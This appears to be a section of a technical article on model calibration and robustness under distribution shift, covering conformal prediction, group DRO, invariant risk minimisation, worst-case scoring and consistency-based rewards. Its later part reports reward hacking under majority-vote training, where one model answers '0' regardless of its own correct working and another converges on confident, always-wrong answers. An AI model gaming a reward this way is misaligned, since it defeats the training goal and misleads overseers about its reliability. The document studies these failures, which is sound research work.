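Yax and colleagues gave each model extra trainable weights and a readout that turned its internal activity into a confidence figure. They trained these to predict the model's accuracy on a question before it answered. They left whole topics out of the training questions. In medicine, for example, the training questions included surgery and pharmacology, while the test questions covered ophthalmology, physiology and skin.

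Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy on the test topics (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. (Some of the improvement may come from reading the figure off the network's activity instead of asking for it.)

However, the trained confidence often followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on the unfamiliar medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model's confidence was far too high on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the success rate of a random guess.

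The opposite happened on arithmetic, where the same model's trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). This "new" topic was close to the old ones, because the test problems were multiplications by a one-digit number and the training set contained harder multiplications as well as easy sums. When the researchers tested models trained on arithmetic with science and medicine questions, confidence followed consistency again. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence tended to follow consistency.

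Yax and colleagues' explanation is that a model can gauge how consistently it would answer any question, but can learn that it is good at multiplication and bad at law only from its results in those subjects. The order of learning fits this explanation. Confidence began to follow consistency early in training. In science and medicine, it began to follow accuracy only later, and only on the training questions.

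A model that bases its confidence on how consistently it gives the same answer will be overconfident when that answer is consistently wrong. Suppose that in the training subjects, a model is right on 90% of the questions to which it nearly always gives the same answer, so it learns to report 90% confidence on such questions. In a subject where its training text repeats a popular misconception, it may be right on only 60% of them, but it still reports 90% because its answers are just as consistent.

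Frontier models make errors of this kind too. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, three of the six models averaged between 0.69 and 1.05 correct matches out of three while reporting 73% to 88% confidence. Random matching would average one. One of these three models got every item wrong in 24 of 42 sessions, against 14 expected by chance. With only three items, the case study can't establish how common such errors are.

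The experiment by Yax and colleagues used only small models, and it measured correlation, which doesn't capture calibration because adding 20 points to every confidence figure would leave the correlation unchanged. The results show which signal confidence follows, but not how much calibration error grows with distance. They may explain why the model that Damani and colleagues trained with a calibration reward did worse on unfamiliar datasets, although that training used a different method. Consistency remains useful on new topics, as the correlation of 0.81 in medicine shows, as long as most of a model's settled answers are right.

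### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, uses a model's past errors to attach a margin to each new prediction, without testing whether the model's own confidence is accurate. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) explains the method and how a change in the data affects it.

Suppose a model predicts how many minutes a journey will take, and a developer has the true times for 99 journeys that weren't used in training. The developer sorts the model's 99 errors by size and finds that the 90th smallest is 12 minutes. For each new journey, the software reports the model's prediction plus or minus 12 minutes. This range has at least a 90% probability of containing the true time.

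If the new journey is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the model is poor or badly calibrated, though the margin is then wider. For a multiple-choice question, the same procedure gives a set of options instead of a range.

The hit rate is the share of ranges that contain the truth. Statisticians call this "coverage", a word also used for the share of questions a model answers. The guaranteed hit rate is an average, so it can be lower in some cases. If nine in ten journeys follow common routes, a 90% hit rate overall could mean about 94% on those routes and 50% on rare ones.

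The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition, but a distribution shift breaks it. Tibshirani and colleagues demonstrated this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a target hit rate of 90%.

| Test data | Method | Average hit rate |
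|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | Ordinary | 90.2% |
| Shifted inputs | Ordinary | 82.2% |
| Shifted inputs | Weighted, with the shift known exactly | 90.8% |

Weighting restores the guarantee by giving each old error a weight equal to how common its input is in the new data divided by how common it was in the old data. Suppose 90 of 100 past journeys followed common routes and 10 followed rare ones, but half of the new journeys follow rare routes. Each error on a common route gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each error on a rare route gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The ten errors on rare routes now carry half of the total weight.

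This makes the result less certain. Those 100 errors are equivalent to only about 36 unweighted ones by a standard formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares). If a new case is so unusual that its weight exceeds 10% of the total, the method returns an unlimited range, which always contains the true value but gives no information about it.

Weighting also has conditions:

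- The relation between inputs and right answers must stay the same.
- Every kind of input in the new data must also occur in the old data. If the old data have no night journeys, no weighting can make up for them.
- The developer must know the weights, or estimate them accurately from a large number of new inputs.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the standard version also assumes that the new distribution doesn't depend on the old data. This can fail when a model's predictions affect the data it sees next, for example because drivers avoid routes with long predicted times. *Robust Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift via Physics-Informed Structural Causal Model* (2024) credits Gibbs and Candès with a different approach, which adjusts the target according to how often recent ranges have missed the true outcome. This works only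 if the true outcomes become known soon after the predictions.

### What unlabelled data can't reveal

Developers usually have many new inputs but few right answers for them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that such data aren't enough to estimate accuracy without an assumption about how the data have shifted. Their result covers arbitrary classifiers and holds even if the developer knows the complete old distribution of inputs and answers and the complete new distribution of inputs. The developer can work out a classifier's accuracy on the new data only if these facts, together with any assumptions about the shift, leave just one possible relation between the new inputs and their right answers.

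In an invented example, half of the patients at one hospital have pneumonia. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of patients with pneumonia and 30% of those without it. A model diagnoses pneumonia at 75% confidence when the shadow is present, and otherwise reports no pneumonia at 87.5% confidence. At this hospital, the model is perfectly calibrated and 80% accurate. At a new hospital, the shadow appears on 36% of X-rays, and nobody has checked the diagnoses. Two kinds of shift could explain the lower rate.

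| At the new hospital | If it is covariate shift | If it is label shift |
|---|---|---|
| What has stayed the same | The chance of pneumonia given the X-ray | How often each group of patients has the shadow |
| X-rays with the shadow | 36% | 36% |
| Patients with pneumonia | 35% | 10% |
| Model's accuracy | 83% | 72% |
| Right when 75% confident | 75% | 25% |
| Right when 87.5% confident | 87.5% | 98.4% |

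The unlabelled X-rays look the same in both cases. Under covariate shift the model stays perfectly calibrated, but under label shift it is overconfident by 50 percentage points whenever it diagnoses pneumonia. A developer who knew which kind of shift had occurred could calculate the model's accuracy. Without that knowledge, no method can give the right figure in both cases.

The same limit applies to certifying calibration. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so a method that could certify calibration on new data without labels would also reveal the model's accuracy on that data. A score calculated on old data, whether a calibration error or a proper scoring rule, therefore can't guarantee calibration on new data without an assumption about what has changed. Moon's confidence threshold relied on such an assumption, and it worked on one set of trivia questions but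 failed on another.

Estimates can still be good when the assumption roughly holds. Garg and colleagues propose finding the confidence level above which the share of old answers matches the model's accuracy on them. If a model gets 80% of the old cases right and 80% of its answers have confidence above 0.7, the cut-off is 0.7. If only 65% of the new answers are above 0.7, the method predicts 65% accuracy on the new data.

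On natural shifts of ImageNet, this estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for the model's average confidence. But when the new pictures showed unfamiliar kinds of a familiar category, its average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across four datasets. The researchers needed labels to measure these errors, so a developer without labels wouldn't know whether an estimate was off by one point or eighteen.

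A developer can learn a lot by checking even a modest number of answers from the new data. If 80% of 400 randomly chosen answers are right, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, however the new data differ from the old. Checking calibration at each level of confidence takes more answers. The developer also has to keep checking, because each result applies only to the data the answers came from.

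## Rewarding robustness

Measuring robustness means comparing a model's performance under different conditions, so a single answer can't show it. A reward for robustness therefore needs a set of conditions and a rule for combining the results. For example, a developer who has labelled answers from several sources can use them for training as well as checking, by rewarding the model for doing well on every source instead of on average.

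### Average loss and worst-case loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples, where loss is a measure of error such as log loss. Researchers call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) starts instead from a set 𝒬 of distributions that the model might meet. With θ for the model's weights, it solves

min over θ [ max over Q in 𝒬 of the expected loss of θ under Q ]

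For each possible θ, this finds the distribution on which the model does worst, then chooses the θ whose worst result is best. Suppose 95% of a developer's X-rays come from a large hospital and 5% from a small one:

| Model | Errors, large hospital | Errors, small hospital | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2% | 40% | 3.9% | 40% |
| Y | 6% | 10% | 6.2% | 10% |

X has the lower average error, but Y has the lower worst-case error. If the small hospital supplied half of the X-rays, X would get 21% wrong and Y would get 8% wrong.

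The result depends on which distributions 𝒬 contains. A very broad set can make a model too pessimistic, because it is trained for distributions that will never occur. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) therefore divide the training examples into named groups and let 𝒬 contain every mixture of them. An average of group losses can't exceed the largest one, so the worst mixture is always a single group. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and trains the model more heavily on those groups.

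They tested this method, group DRO, on three tasks with a known shortcut. In Waterbirds, the model has to tell waterbirds from land birds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, it identifies hair colour, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

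With standard settings, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but hardly at all on the other two tasks. The networks had fitted almost every training example, so the loss was close to zero in every group and the worst-case objective had nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent such a close fit, by penalising large weights or ending training early. These are the results with the best settings for each method:

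| Task | Average accuracy, ERM | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, equal sampling | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On the two image tasks, simply sampling every group equally often achieved nearly nine tenths of that gain. On MultiNLI, equal sampling slightly lowered accuracy in the worst group.

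### Penalties for unstable features

Group DRO needs a group label on every training example, and it was tested on the same groups it was trained on. Other methods aim at conditions that are missing from the training data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) sums the loss over several training environments and adds λ times a penalty, which is high if the model uses features whose best weights differ between environments. In the earlier tissue-image example, the best weight for stain colour might be large at one hospital and small at another, while the best weight for cell shape is the same at both, so a model that uses only shape avoids the penalty.

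But a low penalty doesn't prove that a model has dropped the unstable features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that ignores them on nearly all inputs typical of the training environments but uses them elsewhere. The predictor's penalty stays small, yet it can still fail in environments far enough from the training ones.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared such methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, giving each one the same network architectures, the same random alterations of the training images and the same amount of tuning. Their testbed, DomainBed, covered nine methods and seven image datasets, and they trained 45,900 networks. For each test, they left out one domain, such as sketches, trained on the others, such as photographs and cartoons, and then tested on the one left out.

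No method beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average. When the researchers chose settings using data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0%, the best method 67.2%, invariant risk minimisation 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. This is compatible with the Waterbirds result, because group DRO protects against a change in how common the listed groups are, and a left-out domain isn't a mixture of those groups.

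The penalty did help on one dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label differently in each domain. But the benefit depended on how the researchers chose the settings:

| Settings chosen with | ERM | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Labelled data from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

A developer preparing for an unknown shift has no labelled data from it, so they couldn't have found the settings that gave 70.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

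Later researchers asked why the penalties do so little. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that minimising a penalty and the ordinary loss together leaves the ordinary loss too high, which hurts performance everywhere. It proposes reducing the penalty as far as possible without raising the ordinary loss above its minimum.

Large pretrained models have since changed the problem more than any penalty has. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tested a method that tells the classifier which domain an image comes from. It usually helped on PACS, a DomainBed dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but made little or no difference with the largest pretrained models. With one of those models, the method averaged 98.6%, compared with 85.7% for ERM with an older network in DomainBed. Much of that improvement may come from similar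 images in the pretraining data. The question is open again for newer kinds of data, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) repeats the DomainBed comparison for models that combine several types of input.

### Why worst-case scoring makes forecasts cautious

Worst-case scoring also changes the confidence a model should state. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right in one setting and 90% in another, and the model can't tell which setting it is in. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) proved in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* that, under broad conditions, the forecast with the best worst-case score is the one that would be correct for the most uncertain of the possible distributions. The most uncertain distribution is the one with the highest expected loss even when the forecast is honest.

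For the Brier score, that loss is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. If p lies between 0.7 and 0.9, the most uncertain case is 0.7, so the safest forecast is 70%. The table gives expected Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Stated confidence | If p = 0.7 | If p = 0.8 | If p = 0.9 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

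This safety makes the model underconfident. If p is 0.9, a model that states 70% is 20 percentage points too low. The underconfidence grows as the developer guards against more cases. With a range from 0.6 to 0.9, the safest forecast drops to 60%. Once the range includes 0.5, the safest forecast is 50%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25 whatever p is and doesn't help the user decide whether to trust the answer.

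The safest forecast also depends on the score. The RLCR reward of Damani and colleagues adds a point for a right answer, and the expected reward for stating q is 2pq − q². This always rises with p, so the worst case is the lowest p in the range. If p lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the safest forecast is 30% under the Brier score and 10% under the RLCR reward.

A developer can reduce this caution by counting only the avoidable part of the loss, (q − p)². If the true probability lies between 70% and 90%, the safest forecast is then 80%, which is never off by more than 10 points. Grünwald and Dawid extend their theorem to losses of this kind. They take no position on whether anyone should use worst-case rules, and they warn that such rules have problems. Where possible, it is better to help the model recognise its setting, so that it can state 70% in one and 90% in the other.

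### Rewarding the same answer to different wordings

For language models, the easiest shift to produce is a change of wording. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) found that when one request was worded in different ways, Llama-2-13b-chat's best reply could earn twice the reward of its worst. Because the most damaging wording is hard to find, the paper's min-max training method looks for a damaging change to the model's internal representation of the prompt, then trains the model to do well despite that change. This improved average performance across wordings. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that larger models tend to be more consistent but still give different answers to some reworded questions.

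A developer can also reward agreement directly. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), from Capital One and the University of Maryland, applies this to models that search documents before answering. The model answers six wordings of a question four times each, and each answer earns points for the words it shares with answers to the other wordings. Suppose three wordings produce "Paris", "Paris" and "Lyon", and only exact matches count. Each "Paris" matches one of the other two answers and earns 0.5, while "Lyon" matches neither and earns 0. The scores would be the same if Lyon were the correct answer.

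The team compared three rewards on TriviaQA with a small Qwen model:

| Reward | Accuracy (exact match) | Agreement across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 51.5% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 81.8% |

Adding the agreement reward to the accuracy reward improved accuracy by 6 points. The team suggests that practice on many wordings works like extra training data. For questions with long answers, the team trained a Llama model on agreement alone, without reference answers. Agreement rose by 10 and 6 points on the two datasets. Judged accuracy rose from 74% to 78% on one and fell from 61% to 59% on the other.

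### When models agree on a wrong answer

The team acknowledges that a model can be consistent and unhelpful if it repeats the same wrong or generic answer. Majority-vote training uses a closely related reward. The model answers one question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a point. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this training pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

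*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that learned to answer "0" to unrelated science problems. In one solution, it correctly calculated that a mixture needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It received full reward because all of its other attempts had answered 0.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics using its own majority answers as labels. Nearly all of those answers were wrong from the start. During training, agreement among the model's answers rose towards 100% while its accuracy fell to zero. Anyone using sample agreement to measure confidence would have seen near-certainty from a model that was always wrong.

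Majority-vote rewards can sometimes replace checking against known answers, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when. It examines whether the reward errors across a whole batch of questions have a shared component. Errors without one can cancel out when the training algorithm averages over the batch, but a shared error, such as a habit of answering "0", affects every question in the same direction.

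Rewarding consistency is safer when the reward also includes correctness. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) trains models that score a robot's progress on a task described in words. In addition to the usual penalty for wrong scores, it penalizes variance in the scores when the description is reworded. A model that gave every attempt the same score would avoid the variance penalty but still be penalized for its errors. Both consistency and accuracy improved substantially.

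### Rewarding success on every attempt

Another way to keep correctness in the reward is to give credit only if a model succeeds on all k attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all succeed is pᵏ, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes. At 90% per attempt, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
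|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 0% |
| 20% | 89% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

The rewards in the two columns create opposite incentives. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) considers training for at least one success, on the grounds that users often try a prompt several times and look for a good reply. That reward favours work on hard problems, since raising the success rate per attempt from 10% to 20% adds 24 points. A reward for ten successes favours making nearly reliable behaviour fully reliable, since raising the rate from 90% to 99% adds 55 points. This second reward suits an agent that makes payments, because its user can't discard the failed attempts.

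*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines reliability as the chance that every run of a task succeeds, and contrasts this with the usual training objective, the expected success of a single run. Models can rank differently on the two measures. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on the most tasks, 93.9%, but scored 17.6% for succeeding all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on that measure, with 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single attempts, with 58.3%, but second on 20 successes, with 46.9%. With a 58.3% chance on every task, it would have scored about 0.002% for 20 successes, so it must be highly dependable on nearly half of the tasks and weak on most of the others.

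Used as a training reward, this measure would often give the training algorithm very little to learn from. A model with a 50% chance of success per attempt would succeed on all ten attempts, and so earn the reward, only about once in 1,000 groups. If abstentions counted as failures, the reward would also favour guessing, as a correctness-only reward does.

Rewarding robustness, and not just low randomness, also requires the attempts to differ, for example in wording or in the state of the database, as in the question families in Humanity's First Exam.

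### Shifts that nobody listed

All these rewards cover only the changes their designer thought of, and letting the groups form automatically doesn't remove that weakness. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, group problems by how often the model currently solves them, then give more weight to groups with high loss. The chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts was 9% to 13% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary GRPO training. Nobody had to name the groups, but they still consist of training problems, so the method prepares a model for a harder mix of familiar problems, not for a new kind.

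The best reply to this objection is that broad variation in training can also help with changes that nobody listed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe randomly altering training images as a way to remove features. A model that sees the same object in many colours learns not to rely on colour. If colour is the shortcut that fails in the new domain, accuracy there should improve, though they add that this takes some luck.

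The evidence for the reply is mixed. Varied training data gave CLIP most of its advantage on shifted images, though that data probably included images similar to some of them. The Capital One and Maryland team found that agreement training on one dataset of long answers also improved agreement on another. But the networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on one type of image noise often failed on a similar-looking type. For unlisted shifts, the variety of the training data seems to matter more than whether the objective uses the average or the worst case, but varied data doesn't guarantee robustness.

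Variation can also do harm if it changes the right answer. Randomly changing the colours of tomatoes in training images would spoil a classifier that sorts ripe ones from unripe ones. A developer therefore has to judge which changes should not affect the answer. The developer can also keep one kind of variation, such as spelling mistakes, out of the reward and use it only for testing, to find out whether the training helps with kinds of variation it didn't include.
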